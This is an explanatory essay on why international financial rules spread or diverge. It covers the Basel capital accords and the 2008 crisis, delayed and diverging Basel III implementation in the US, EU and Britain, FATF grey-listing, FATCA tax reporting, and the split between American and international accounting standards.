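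Ideas from international policy circles also influenced regulators. A small agency may save money by copying rules that others have already tested, though a rule that works in London may not work in a country with few trained supervisors. Beck, Jones and Knaack (2019) warn in *Mind the gap* that adopting the standards without adapting them brings substantial costs and risks, especially for low- and lower-middle-income countries. They too cite reputation and competition as reasons regulators adopt the standards anyway.

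Other groups resisted adoption. In some countries politicians wanted to keep directing credit to favoured parts of the economy, small domestic banks opposed the standards, and regulators doubted that they could apply such complex rules or that the rules were worth having. As a result, some regulators adopted the main parts of each new standard as it appeared, others moved more slowly and adopted only a few parts, and some kept rules based on the simpler standards of the 1980s.

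These cases suggest that a country's incentive to copy the rule depends on who holds power there. A large bank that borrows abroad may gain from its country's reputation for sound regulation, while a small rural bank may have to pay for new reports and software without ever dealing with a foreign lender.

### When the shared rule is wrong

Basel I treated very different loans as equally risky. A company loan of 100 required 8 of capital whether the borrower was a strong exporter or a shop close to bankruptcy. The shop would normally pay a higher interest rate, so a bank that wanted a better return on its capital had a reason to choose the riskier borrower.

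Mortgages had the same problem. Romano thinks a low weight was plausible in the 1980s, when mortgages went to people with good credit. By the mid-2000s American lenders were also offering subprime mortgages to people with poor credit, assuming that rising house prices would let these borrowers refinance. Banks needed no more capital for these loans than for safer mortgages.

Banks also bundled mortgages and sold securities that paid out from the borrowers' repayments. Credit rating agencies gave many of these securities investment-grade ratings, even when some of the mortgages were subprime. Basel II (2004) used such ratings to set capital requirements. Romano calculates that a bank needed $80 of capital for a $1,000 company loan and $40 for a $1,000 mortgage, but only $16 for $1,000 of investment-grade mortgage securities. With $40 of capital, a bank could hold either $1,000 of mortgages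 or $2,500 of the securities.

Basel II allowed the largest banks to use models to calculate their capital requirements, subject to limits and their regulator's approval. These models usually produced lower requirements than the standard weights, partly because they accounted for how far different assets tended to lose value together. When prices fell, the models also led many banks to sell at the same time, because the banks had bought similar assets and measured risk in similar ways. These sales pushed prices down further.

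Basel II cannot have caused most of the American losses, because the United States was only beginning to adopt it when the crisis started. American regulators had already written a separate rule that let banks rely on credit ratings for securitised assets. Basel I also had a gap. Banks could move mortgages into separate vehicles that borrowed through short-term debt called asset-backed commercial paper. The banks needed no capital for that debt and relatively little for the guarantees they gave to support it.

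When more subprime borrowers began to default, lenders could not tell which institutions would bear the losses. They refused to renew short-term loans, so institutions that relied on this funding had to sell assets into a falling market. Shortly before the crisis, commercial banks sponsored $714 billion of asset-backed commercial paper funded in dollars, and non-American banks accounted for $412 billion of it.

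Levinson (2010), in *Faulty Basel*, concludes that international agreements on banking and securities did little to protect against the meltdown. Romano goes further, arguing that harmonisation helped spread it. Her best evidence is that banks held more mortgage securities, on average, than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds, and that banks' holdings were more concentrated in these securities. The other investors could buy the same securities but did not have the same capital rule, so the rule probably did steer banks towards mortgage securities.

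It is harder to show that a common rule turned an American crisis into a worldwide one. Banks often copy each other without prompting from regulators, as Romano acknowledges, partly because a government is more likely to rescue them if they all fail together. *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* (Goodhart and Wagner, 2012) observes that the largest institutions had become very similar and operated in the same global markets. Separate national rules might also have favoured mortgages, since several governments wanted their banks to lend for housing.

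The accord also did not prevent the United States from setting stricter rules. Its regulators could have raised capital requirements for subprime mortgages on their own, but politicians of both parties wanted more people to own homes. Many subprime lenders were not banks anyway. The need for international agreement may have discouraged regulators from revising the weights, but domestic politics would have been an obstacle regardless.

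The zero weight for government bonds caused a similar problem in Europe. Romano argues that it encouraged banks to hold too much government debt and so contributed to the euro area's debt crisis, when investors feared that Greece would default.

Both examples count against risk weights as much as against harmonisation. Romano accepts that a common leverage ratio would not push banks towards the same assets, because it treats every asset alike. Its weakness is that a bank could hold riskier assets without needing more capital. Still, countries could share such a rule without having to agree on which loans are safe.

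### Should countries be allowed to depart from the standard?

Romano's *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) proposes a procedure for letting countries depart from the shared rules. A country would submit its plan to the other members for review. If they approved it, they would monitor its effect on the global financial system and withdraw permission if the risk of a wider crisis increased as a result. Banks in different countries would then have less reason to make the same mistake, and regulators could compare how different rules worked.

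The main objection is that exceptions would bring back the competition the accord was supposed to stop. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) warns that differences between jurisdictions can encourage firms to move activities to less regulated markets. BIS's *Convergence in the prudential regulation of banks* adds that these differences create an uneven playing field for banks that operate in several countries and may discourage them from entering new markets. Both discuss differences in how countries apply Basel III, the later standard, rather than Romano's procedure, but exceptions could cause the same problems.

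How strong this objection is depends on what the exception changes. Suppose a country raises the mortgage weight from 50 to 80 percent and cuts the company-loan weight from 100 to 70 percent. The bank in the table would still have 150 of weighted assets and need 12 of capital, so the rule would be no looser for that bank. But a bank that lends only to companies would need 5.6 of capital for every 100 of loans instead of 8. It could offer cheaper loans than a foreign competitor, and other countries might want the same exception.

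Reviewers could try to reject departures that give a country's banks this kind of advantage, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a departure made a global crisis more likely. Romano emphasises how poorly anyone can measure this danger, and cites a survey that found ten definitions of systemic risk and thirty-one ways of measuring it. Her doubts are a good reason not to trust a single set of weights, but they also weaken her proposed safeguard. A bad exception might look harmless for years, as subprime mortgages did while house prices were rising.

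Monitoring would still give other regulators more information about a country's departure from the standard than they would otherwise have. But the Committee could not force a member to follow the standard. A small country that depends on its reputation might comply anyway, while a country with a dominant financial centre would have much less to lose by refusing.

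## Why are the last Basel III rules arriving late and in different versions?

The United States agreed to the last part of Basel III in December 2017 but still had not issued a final rule to implement it by early December 2026. The European Union and Britain have delayed parts of their own versions, mainly because they do not know what the United States will do.

### What the Committee agreed

When the Basel Committee began Basel III in 2010, it raised the amount of capital banks needed and narrowed what counted as capital. Most capital now had to be common equity tier 1 (CET1), which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. The CET1 minimum is 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, with a buffer of 2.5 percent on top. A bank that dips into the buffer has to restrict its dividends. The largest banks also face a surcharge, because their failure would do more damage. *Basel III proposal,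 GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026), a staff memo to the board of the Federal Reserve, reports that large American banks have more than doubled their capital since the crisis, adding over $1 trillion.

Large banks could still use their own models to estimate risk, and the December 2017 package mostly tries to limit this. Its main tool is the output floor, which requires a bank to count risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5 percent of the figure from the Committee's standard formulas, however low its own models put them. If the formulas give 100 and the models give 60, a bank with an 8 percent capital requirement would need 4.8 of capital without the floor and 5.8 with it. The package also replaced banks' models for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems, with a formula.

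The Committee wrote its new rules for trading risk, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), separately. It published them in 2016 and revised them in 2019, but regulators treat them as part of the same final package. They cover the shares, bonds and derivatives that banks hold to trade. Banks used to measure the risk with value-at-risk, the loss they should exceed on only a few days in every hundred. Value-at-risk doesn't measure how bad the losses on those days get, so the FRTB replaces it with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days.

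Suppose one portfolio loses 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 on its five worst days out of a hundred, and another loses 10, 20, 40, 60 and 120. Value-at-risk, taken as the smallest of the five losses, is 10 for both. Expected shortfall, their average, is 12 for the first and 50 for the second. The second portfolio's losses are more like those of banks that traded mortgage securities in 2008.

The Committee originally asked its members to apply everything from January 2022. When the pandemic began, it gave them another year.

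### How the American rule shrank

American regulators published their first proposal in July 2023. It went well beyond the international standard and applied in full to every bank with at least $100 billion in assets, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Re-Proposal* (2026). The regulators estimated that it would raise capital requirements by 16 percent for the affected holding companies, while Banking Dive puts the increase at 19 percent for the biggest banks. The proposal failed because Congress, the banking industry and some Federal Reserve governors opposed it, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026).

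Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a milder plan in a September 2024 speech. Michelle Bowman succeeded him, and the regulators issued new proposals on 19 March 2026.

| Version | Banks covered by the estimate | Change in required CET1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal of July 2023 | Affected bank holding companies | +16% |
| Plan of September 2024 | Global systemically important banks | +9% |
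| March 2026: Basel III proposal alone | Largest and most international banks | +1.4% |
| March 2026: with the new surcharge | The same | −2.4% |
| March 2026: with the stress-test changes too | The same | −4.8% |

The 2023 and 2024 figures come from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, and the 2026 figures come from Aiken and colleagues. The figures cover different groups of banks, so the differences between years are only approximate.

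News reports give the 2026 cut in the largest banks' capital requirements as either 2.4 or 4.8 percent, and both are correct. For every 100 of CET1 capital these banks must hold today, the Basel III proposal would require 101.4. A separate proposal to recalculate the surcharge on the largest banks would take off 3.8, leaving 97.6, a cut of 2.4 percent. Changes to the Federal Reserve's stress tests would take off another 2.4, leaving 95.2, a cut of 4.8 percent. A third figure, 6 percent, is for a broader kind of capital and includes the effect of a looser leverage rule that the Federal Reserve finalised in November 2025.

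The Basel III part of the package would slightly raise requirements, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve simulates a severe recession and uses the results to set an extra buffer. Both make banks hold capital against trading and operational losses. To avoid counting these losses twice, the staff proposed removing part of them from the tests. That would lower requirements by 4.3 percent, about three times what the Basel rule adds, although other changes to the tests would raise them by 1.9 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes to the stress tests on 30 September, and their effect may differ from the March estimate.

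The Basel rule itself has taken longer. In May, Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the proposal set no deadline, which would make it hard for banks' risk teams to get the resources to start work. According to EconoTimes, Bowman testified on 1 December that the Federal Reserve expected to finalise the rule shortly, but she gave no date.

### How the delay spread

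The EU applied the rest of the final package on 1 January 2025, but it had kept the option to change the trading rules (the FRTB). Article 461a of its capital law requires the European Commission to monitor how other countries apply these rules, and lets it temporarily change the European version if those countries deviate significantly. The Commission's reason is that banks in wholesale markets can easily offer their products across borders.

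The Commission used this power in July 2024 to move the start of the trading rules from 2025 to 2026. It cited delays in other jurisdictions with many internationally active banks, according to the legal text published by Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law. A year later it postponed the rules again, to January 2027. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation delaying application date of own funds requirements for market risk* (2025) also links this second delay to delay and uncertainty in other jurisdictions.

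That used up the two years of postponement the law allowed, so on 4 June 2026 the Commission adopted a different measure, to run for three years from January 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* describes its main element as a multiplier that offsets the effect on banks whose requirements would otherwise rise. If a bank needed 100 of capital for its trading under the old rules and 130 under the new ones, a multiplier of about 0.77 would bring it back to 100. The bank would use the new calculation but hold no more capital than before. The Standard's *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* calls the measure a three-year delay, which is a fair description of its effect on such a bank.

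The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had three months to object and could extend this to six, until about 4 December. They were still examining the measure in early August, according to Mondaq's *Daily FSR Update* (2026). By then the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, had advised national supervisors not to prioritise enforcing another part of the FRTB, the rules that separate the assets a bank trades from those it keeps.

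Britain delayed more of the package. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, postponed its whole version by a year, to January 2027. It cited uncertainty about when the United States would apply its rules, and concerns about competitiveness and growth. In July 2025 it proposed waiting until January 2028 to apply the rules for banks that use their own models of trading risk.

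### Strict only if the others are

In the earlier game between two regulators, each did better with lax rules whatever the other did. The European and British decisions suggest a different game, in which each regulator wants to be strict as long as the other is. Suppose a country that is lax while the other is strict now scores 3 instead of 5, perhaps because foreign customers trust its banks less. The scores are again invented, and country A's score is listed first.

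| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A lax** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A knows that B will be strict, it does better by being strict too, with 4 instead of 3. If A knows that B will be lax, it does better by being lax, with 2 instead of 1. When A is unsure, let q be the probability it gives to B being strict. A strict rule is then worth 4q + (1 − q) to A on average, and a lax rule 3q + 2(1 − q). The strict rule is better if

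q > 1/2

A can therefore want strict rules everywhere and still wait, because it thinks B is more likely than not to stay lax. A proposal from B without a deadline could be enough to make A wait, even if B has not rejected the standard.

The problem gets worse with more countries. The EU was waiting for the United States and Britain, while Britain was waiting for the United States. US hesitation therefore delayed the EU both directly and by delaying Britain. A delay in a small financial centre would matter much less, because few banks elsewhere would lose business to it.

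Simmons assumed the dominant centre would choose a strict rule for domestic reasons and stick to it. American regulators responded to domestic pressure here too, but most of it pushed them towards a later and looser rule. The size of the American market, which helped Basel I spread, gave other countries a reason to wait this time.

European officials may also have used the American delay as a respectable reason to grant relief that their banks would probably have requested anyway. But the EU applied the rules on ordinary lending without waiting for the United States, and held back the trading rules. A Spanish bank lending to local households has little to fear from lighter capital rules in New York, whereas a Paris trading desk competes with American banks for the same clients. This pattern suggests that the EU really was worried about competition, although it may have delayed the trading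 rules because they are unusually complicated.

It is also too early to call this a race to the bottom. The EU multiplier mainly cancels an increase that had not yet happened. The United States is proposing to cut existing requirements, but it is not doing so to match a European cut. A race would need the EU to go below its current requirements and the United States to respond.

### Do they still share a standard?

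All three jurisdictions say they are still committed to Basel III. Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve's March meeting, said the American proposal would help fulfil the country's commitment to Basel III (Federal Reserve, 2026). Maria Luís Albuquerque, the EU commissioner for financial services, said the June measure maintained the EU's commitment to the standards. On this reading, the jurisdictions disagree only about timing and calibration (the exact numbers in the rules).

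Some of the evidence supports them. According to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), the new American proposal drops the extra charges of 2023 for mortgages, consumer loans and company loans to align more closely with international standards. Part of the fall from 16 percent to 1.4 percent therefore brought the United States nearer to Basel. The American rule would also be stricter than Basel in one important respect, because it would bar the largest banks from using their own models for credit risk. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) records a staff member telling the governors in March that the proposal as a whole would still require more capital than the Basel standards.

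Barr, who was still a governor, cast the only vote against the proposals. He counted more than 20 material departures from Basel that lowered requirements, and said he feared a "race to the bottom". Several of the departures concern trading. The proposal drops the output floor for trading risk and uses the standard formula as a cap. If the formula gives 100, a bank whose model gives 60 can use 60, and a bank whose model gives 120 can use 100. The proposal also reduces the penalty for risks with too little price data to model. It gives all securitisations a favourable treatment that Basel reserves for those meeting certain standards of structure and transparency.

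Barr and the staff could both be right, because the rule might be stricter than Basel's for a bank that mainly lends and looser for one that mainly trades. The effect on trading also depends on which risks are counted. The staff estimated that the 2026 package, including the stress-test changes, would cut requirements for market risk by about 6 percent. Requirements for trading as a whole would rise moderately once they included the risk that derivative customers don't pay and the operational risk of trading. An average across all of a bank's business may be the wrong measure of convergence, because foreign regulators are likely to react most to the rules for the business their own banks could lose.

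*Courting Crisis* (2026), a post by Kress and two colleagues, argues that the proposals would substantially weaken the rules for the largest American banks. The staff answer that requirements would probably remain at least as strict as before the pandemic. That is a reasonable defence of the proposals' safety, but it doesn't show that the United States is applying the 2017 agreement.

The distinction between a standard and its calibration is also rather weak for bank capital, since a capital rule consists largely of numbers. The delay matters too. If the EU measure runs its full course, the trading rules will not fully apply to European banks until 2030, fourteen years after the Committee first published them. If a crisis came before then, many of those banks would have only the capital that the old rules required.

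Bowman said at the March meeting that if the Committee demanded "blind adherence", she would question whether the United States should take part. Her point about national differences is partly valid. American law, for example, bars regulators from basing risk weights on external credit ratings, which many other countries use. But such a law cannot explain why the United States would turn a floor into a cap.

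An American final rule would end much of the uncertainty, but it might not bring the others back to the Committee's text. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the American rejection of the output floor leaves the EU with difficult decisions. In May, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission would start work on new trading rules later in the year to keep a level playing field with the United States. The Commission was still preparing them on 3 December. *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that dealers wanted the new rules to recognise that losses in one asset class may not coincide with losses in another. The American proposal already gives banks more credit for diversification than Basel does. If the Commission agrees with the dealers, European and American trading rules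 could become more alike as both move away from the international standard.

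## How were unwilling countries brought to adopt money-laundering and tax-reporting rules?

Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through banks, companies or property until they look legitimate. Rules against it require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Tax-reporting rules require banks to tell foreign tax offices about accounts held by those countries' residents. Both sets of rules take away secrecy that some customers pay well for.

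Havens that keep secrecy also gain when others give it up. Suppose ten havens hold $100 billion each. If five ended secrecy and all their money moved to the other five, those five would hold an average of $200 billion each. Simmons quotes bankers in Liechtenstein who saw even mild duties to report suspicious activity as a direct threat to the country's competitiveness. Swiss officials had long said that bank secrecy contributed to their high standard of living. For a small territory with few resources, secrecy and loose supervision could even look like a development policy. In the condition r + p > 1, r was close to zero or negative for these places, so adoption depended almost entirely on outside pressure.

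### Why the United States could not do it alone

In 1986 the United States was the only country where money laundering was a crime. Two years later Congress tried to spread the American approach through the Kerry Amendment, part of a drug law. The amendment required the Treasury to negotiate with foreign governments so that their banks would record cash deposits over $10,000 and share information with American drug investigators. If a bank refused, the president could shut it out of the American clearing system, through which banks settle dollar payments.

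The threat achieved little, and the fear of encouraging foreign alternatives was only one reason. Simmons reports that the Treasury opposed the amendment and that officials worried about retaliation against American banks. Laundering was also too widespread for a campaign against individual banks to stop it. The penalty was probably also too severe to be a convincing threat. Excluding a large foreign bank would have disrupted payments to American companies, so the bank had good reason to doubt the president would do it.

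The United States needed allies, and with European support it got the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) established in 1989. The European Union also found it difficult to apply pressure alone. In 2019, its member governments rejected a separate European list of high-risk countries.

### From recommendations to a public list

The FATF published its 40 Recommendations in 1990, asking governments to make laundering drug profits a crime, pass laws for seizing criminal assets and ban anonymous accounts. Members then examined one another's laws and discussed the results. Sanctions ranged from a letter from the FATF's president to expulsion. Turkey, for several years the only member that had not made money laundering a crime, changed its laws substantially after the FATF sanctioned it.

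FATF members did not originally plan to shame countries in public. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, point out that in the early years members could not even agree on a "white list" of countries with strong controls. But peer review could not reach countries outside the group. In 1996 a Seychelles law offered anonymity and immunity from prosecution to anyone who put more than $10 million into approved investments, and the FATF publicly condemned it.

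In 2000 the FATF began listing uncooperative countries and territories, and named more than twenty within about two years. The list included Liechtenstein, Russia, Israel and several small islands. By 2006 the FATF had removed them all. Members then suspended the process, largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had strongly criticised it. The FATF tried a new procedure in 2007 and adopted roughly the present one in 2010.

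In October 2024, for example, the FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list for weaknesses in detecting and preventing illicit payments. The government agreed to an action plan covering supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), the government strengthened bank supervision, gave authorities better access to information on who owns companies, and increased prosecutions. In June 2026 the FATF judged the plan substantially complete and arranged a visit to check that the reforms were working. It removed the country from the list on 30 October.

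Bulgaria, Monaco and the Democratic Republic of Congo left the grey list on the same day, and no country joined it, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). Applying these changes and the June changes in the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) to the February list in Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) leaves 18 names.

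| List | What the FATF asks | Jurisdictions after 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Black, with countermeasures | Other countries should take countermeasures | Iran, North Korea |
| Black, without countermeasures | Banks should make enhanced checks in proportion to the risk | Myanmar |
| Grey | The listed country should complete an action plan under monitoring | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen |

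Two of these countries have deadlines. The FATF will consider countermeasures against Myanmar, where criminals run large online scams, if the country does not make more progress by February 2027. The FATF also expects tangible improvements from Vietnam by then.

The FATF evaluates rich countries too. In the latest round, it adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026 and on Mexico and the United States in October. The October reports are due for publication in December. No full FATF member is currently on the grey list, but Argentina, Greece and Türkiye were all on it as members in the early 2010s.

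### What banks do with the list

Grey-listing does not restrict any transaction. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Verastegui Lira, 2026) explains that banks may react anyway because they face more risk from their own regulators and because a grey-listed country might later move to the black list.

Suppose an importer in Abidjan owes dollars to a supplier abroad. Its local bank usually pays through a correspondent, a foreign bank that holds an account for it and can reach the dollar system. American law requires the correspondent to consider, among other things, how well the local bank's country controls money laundering. Once that country is listed, the correspondent may ask for more documents, charge more or close the account. In a talk published by UCLA, the political scientist Julia Morse said that banks, firms and individuals in listed countries face payment delays and higher costs. The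 abstract of her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, reproduced by International Law Reporter (2022), describes how the FATF enlisted global banks in this effort. These delays and costs can give local banks that used to resist new laws a reason to lobby for them.

This avoids much of what went wrong with the Kerry Amendment. Each correspondent bank makes its own judgement, and can raise its prices without cutting anyone off. No president has to order a bank's exclusion, and a country that wants to retaliate has no single decision to retaliate against.

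### Does listing change laws, and does it move money?

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) tests this explanation on one of the FATF's central demands, that countries make financing terrorism a crime. Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries passed such a law between 2010 and 2015. A version of the analysis in the article's appendix covers 137 countries, 74 of which passed the law during that period. At any given time, a listed country that had not yet passed the law was about nine times as likely to do so as a comparable unlisted one. The standard error implies a range of roughly 5 to 17 times.

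Listing itself seems to have sped up reform. The FATF lists countries with weak laws, which have the most left to reform, so listed countries might have acted faster anyway. But Morse found that countries eligible for listing but not listed did not act noticeably faster than others.

It is less clear that banks were responsible. A listed country also gets specific demands, regular reviews and diplomatic attention, and it usually has to pass the law to get off the list. Morse's main evidence for market pressure is that listing had a stronger effect in countries more integrated into international markets. In the 137-country version, each point on her measure of integration multiplied the effect by about 1.18. That is consistent with pressure from banks, but listing was also associated with a large effect in countries with ordinary levels of integration.

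Morse also examined cross-border bank liabilities, which are mostly deposits and debt securities. In one set of estimates in the appendix, these were 23 to 25 percent lower while a country was on the list. She then repeated the analysis as if the 2010 to 2012 listings had happened in 2006 to 2008 and found no significant effect, which makes it less likely that listed countries had always behaved differently.

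Case-Ruchala and Nance repeated one of her lending models and found that only 10 of the 47 listed countries remained in the data, because the others lacked figures for inflation, debt or another control variable. When they dropped the control variables, the negative effect remained among those 10 countries but was statistically indistinguishable from zero across all 47. They also found no effect on cross-border portfolio investment.

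This seriously weakens the claim that listing generally drives money out of countries, though it does not show that listing is harmless. The control variables made little difference in the small sample, but they might have mattered more among the 37 countries it left out. Higher fees and slower payments could also hurt businesses without visibly reducing deposits.

Earlier research was inconsistent too. Case-Ruchala and Nance cite a 2009 study of tax havens by Kudrle, which found that bank assets and liabilities fell after some listings and rose after others. The evidence that listings affected the movement of money is therefore considerably weaker than the evidence that they changed laws.

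Listing could still change laws without moving much money, because a finance minister may act out of fear of losses that never happen. Case-Ruchala and Nance suggest that officials may still hold an outdated belief about how investors react. They also cite other explanations, including embarrassment among peers and the FATF's success in persuading officials that laundering is an important problem. Nance has argued that the FATF has had more influence when it spread knowledge than when it stressed enforcement.

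Pressure also produced more agreement on some rules than on others. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96 percent of states are compliant or largely compliant with the FATF's demand to make money laundering a crime, though this doesn't show whether banks obey the laws. But when Simmons wrote, few countries had adopted the American rule that banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, which most banks had lobbied hard against. Reporting these transactions costs banks money each day, whereas the passing of a criminal law costs them little.

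### Tax evasion and the 30 percent penalty

The United States returned to direct pressure in 2010, after the Swiss bank UBS admitted helping Americans hide money from the tax authorities. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) requires foreign banks to identify and report accounts held by Americans. If a bank refuses, anyone paying it interest, dividends or certain other income from American sources must withhold 30 percent of the payment.

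Suppose a bank receives $1 billion a year in such payments, for itself and its customers, and earns $50 million from Americans who want secrecy. If it refused to report, it would put $300 million of those payments at risk to protect $50 million in earnings. A small bank with no American investments could ignore the law, but few international banks could avoid the world's largest securities market.

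But many banks could not legally comply, because secrecy or data-protection laws at home barred them from handing over customers' details. They needed their own governments to make a deal with the United States. Under the most common type of agreement, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the information to the United States. Under another type, they report directly to the American tax authority with their government's permission. More than a hundred jurisdictions now have such an agreement.

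FATCA and the Kerry Amendment both threatened access to the American financial system, but FATCA's threat was easier to believe because the law withheld a share of certain payments instead of stopping all of them, and it applied automatically, without a decision by the president. FATCA also required the kind of information that other large governments wanted about their own taxpayers. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain worked with the United States on the model agreement and then pushed for a similar exchange among themselves.

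The OECD published the resulting Common Reporting Standard in 2014. Under it, banks identify customers who are tax residents of other participating jurisdictions, and tax authorities exchange information about them every year. The first exchanges took place in 2017, and more than a hundred jurisdictions have joined. The standard took much of its method from FATCA but has no 30 percent penalty. By then, FATCA's penalty had already led banks to build systems to find American customers, which they could adapt for others.

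FATCA also weakened resistance inside the European Union, where Luxembourg and Austria had long used their vetoes on tax matters to protect bank secrecy. Under an EU directive, a member that cooperated more widely on tax with a non-EU country could not refuse the same cooperation to another member that asked. Once Luxembourg and Austria had to cooperate with the United States, they had much less bank secrecy left to protect.

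### Why the United States could stay outside

The United States never joined the Common Reporting Standard. Under many of its FATCA agreements it sends some information abroad, such as the interest American banks pay to foreign individuals, but it does not generally send account balances or identify the people behind companies that hold accounts. The Obama administration asked Congress for powers to collect and share more, but Congress did not grant them. Bankers' associations in Florida and Texas sued over a rule requiring banks to report interest paid to foreign depositors.

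The political scientist Lukas Hakelberg attributes this mainly to power in *The Hypocritical Hegemon* (2020). In his account, the United States could impose reporting on foreign banks and exempt its own because no other government controlled access to such large markets. The EU had a big enough economy to make a serious threat, but its tax decisions require every member government to agree. American politics determined how Washington used its advantage. FATCA put most of its costs on foreign banks, whereas American banks would have lost some of their foreign customers under full reciprocity.

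Hakelberg's account explains the American exemption better than the idea that governments were solving a shared problem. It explains less well why France and Germany adopted the common standard so eagerly. They wanted the information for themselves, and American pressure on the havens gave them an opportunity to get it.

The case fits poorly with Simmons's framework, which assumes that the dominant centre adopts a strict rule at home and then worries about laxity elsewhere. Here the centre demanded more from others than from its own banks. Simmons's point about holdouts still applies, but the dominant centre is now the holdout that stands to gain customers from everyone else's transparency.

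### Who pays for the pressure?

Most of the countries now on the FATF's grey list are poor or have weak governments, and none had a full member's vote on the rules. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that, according to the FATF's president in October, evaluators had rated 84 percent of assessed outcomes in the world's least developed countries as having low effectiveness. Those countries may be especially exposed to criminals, but the ratings also suggest that the standards require inspectors, prosecutors and records that many of them lack. GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* adds that member states have politicised a listing process that ought to be technical.

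Banks can make matters worse by dropping whole countries or types of customer, which is known as de-risking. Suppose a charity's account earns a bank $20,000 a year and checking it costs $5,000. If the bank expects a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $200 million penalty, that adds an average of $20,000 a year in costs. The account then loses money on average, so the bank has a reason to close it even if the charity is almost certainly honest. Just Security describes how grey-listing harms civil society in Africa, where donors and banks may treat an entire country as high-risk and suddenly slow or stop funding.

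Tax-reporting rules have also excluded some people and countries. Some foreign banks turned away American customers to avoid the work FATCA required. Countries using the common standard are expected to protect the data they receive and usually to send data in return, so poor countries with weak tax administrations have found it hard to benefit.

Financial rules may also affect trade and investment. Morse (2020), in *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, argues that banking rules adopted by large economies after 2008 unintentionally reduced trade finance for weaker ones, and associates international financial cooperation with significant declines in exports. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) find that countries trade and invest more with each other when their compliance with money-laundering rules is more similar. Shared rules could make business cheaper between countries that can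 meet them and harder for those that cannot. But countries that already trade a lot also have more reason to adopt similar rules, so the second finding does not show that harmonisation caused the extra trade.

The FATF replies that banks are overreacting. It does not ask them to apply enhanced checks to every customer connected with a grey-listed country, and it says that even its measures on Myanmar should not disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or money that migrants send home. This answers the charge that the FATF requires de-risking, but it does little for the charity in the example, because the bank still earns $20,000 and fears the penalty. The bank's national supervisor could change that calculation by making clear that reasonable checks are enough, but the FATF can only recommend that it do so.

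In October the FATF also agreed to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little capacity, so that they can start with the reforms likely to matter most, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). It is keeping the same standards, so poor countries may be able to make reforms in a more realistic order but will still have little say over what the standards require.

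## Why are there still two sets of accounting standards?

Accounting standards spread without a blacklist or a 30 percent penalty because companies that adopted a foreign standard could gain access to foreign investors. But listed companies still use two main sets. The IASB, a private board, writes the international standards, known as IFRS. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), also private, writes the American ones, which American listed companies must follow.

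The choice of accounting standards can turn a profit into a loss. On 5 October 1993, Daimler-Benz, the maker of Mercedes cars, became the first German company to list its shares in New York. To qualify, it had to restate its accounts under American rules. The Independent (1993) reported that the restated accounts showed a loss of DM949 million for the first half of the year, while the German accounts showed a small profit. For the whole of 1993, Simmons gives a profit of DM615 million under German rules and a loss of DM1.8 billion under American ones.

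German rules let companies set aside generous provisions in good years and release them in bad ones. Suppose a company earns 100 one year and loses 40 the next. If it sets aside 60 in the first year and releases it in the second, it reports profits of 40 and 20. Without the provision, it reports a profit of 100 and then a loss of 40. The total is 60 either way, but with the provision, shareholders can't see from the reported profits that the business lost money in the second year.

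Simmons links the difference in accounting standards to how companies raised money. Companies in the United States and Britain relied heavily on capital markets, so their accounts had to inform shareholders about profits. Germany, France and several other continental countries based company accounts on tax records and gave more weight to long-term income.

### When the American rules were ahead

In 2001, Simmons expected market pressure to move other countries towards American accounting rules, because the SEC, the American securities regulator, required them for a New York listing. Veba, then Germany's fourth-largest company, had adopted them in April 1996. Easdaq, a new European stock market set up at the European Commission's initiative, also chose them.

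Simmons reasoned that a company pays once to change its accounting but pays every year to maintain two sets of accounts. If changing costs $20 million and a second set costs $4 million a year, the change pays for itself after five years. She saw almost no reason for a company or country to switch back.

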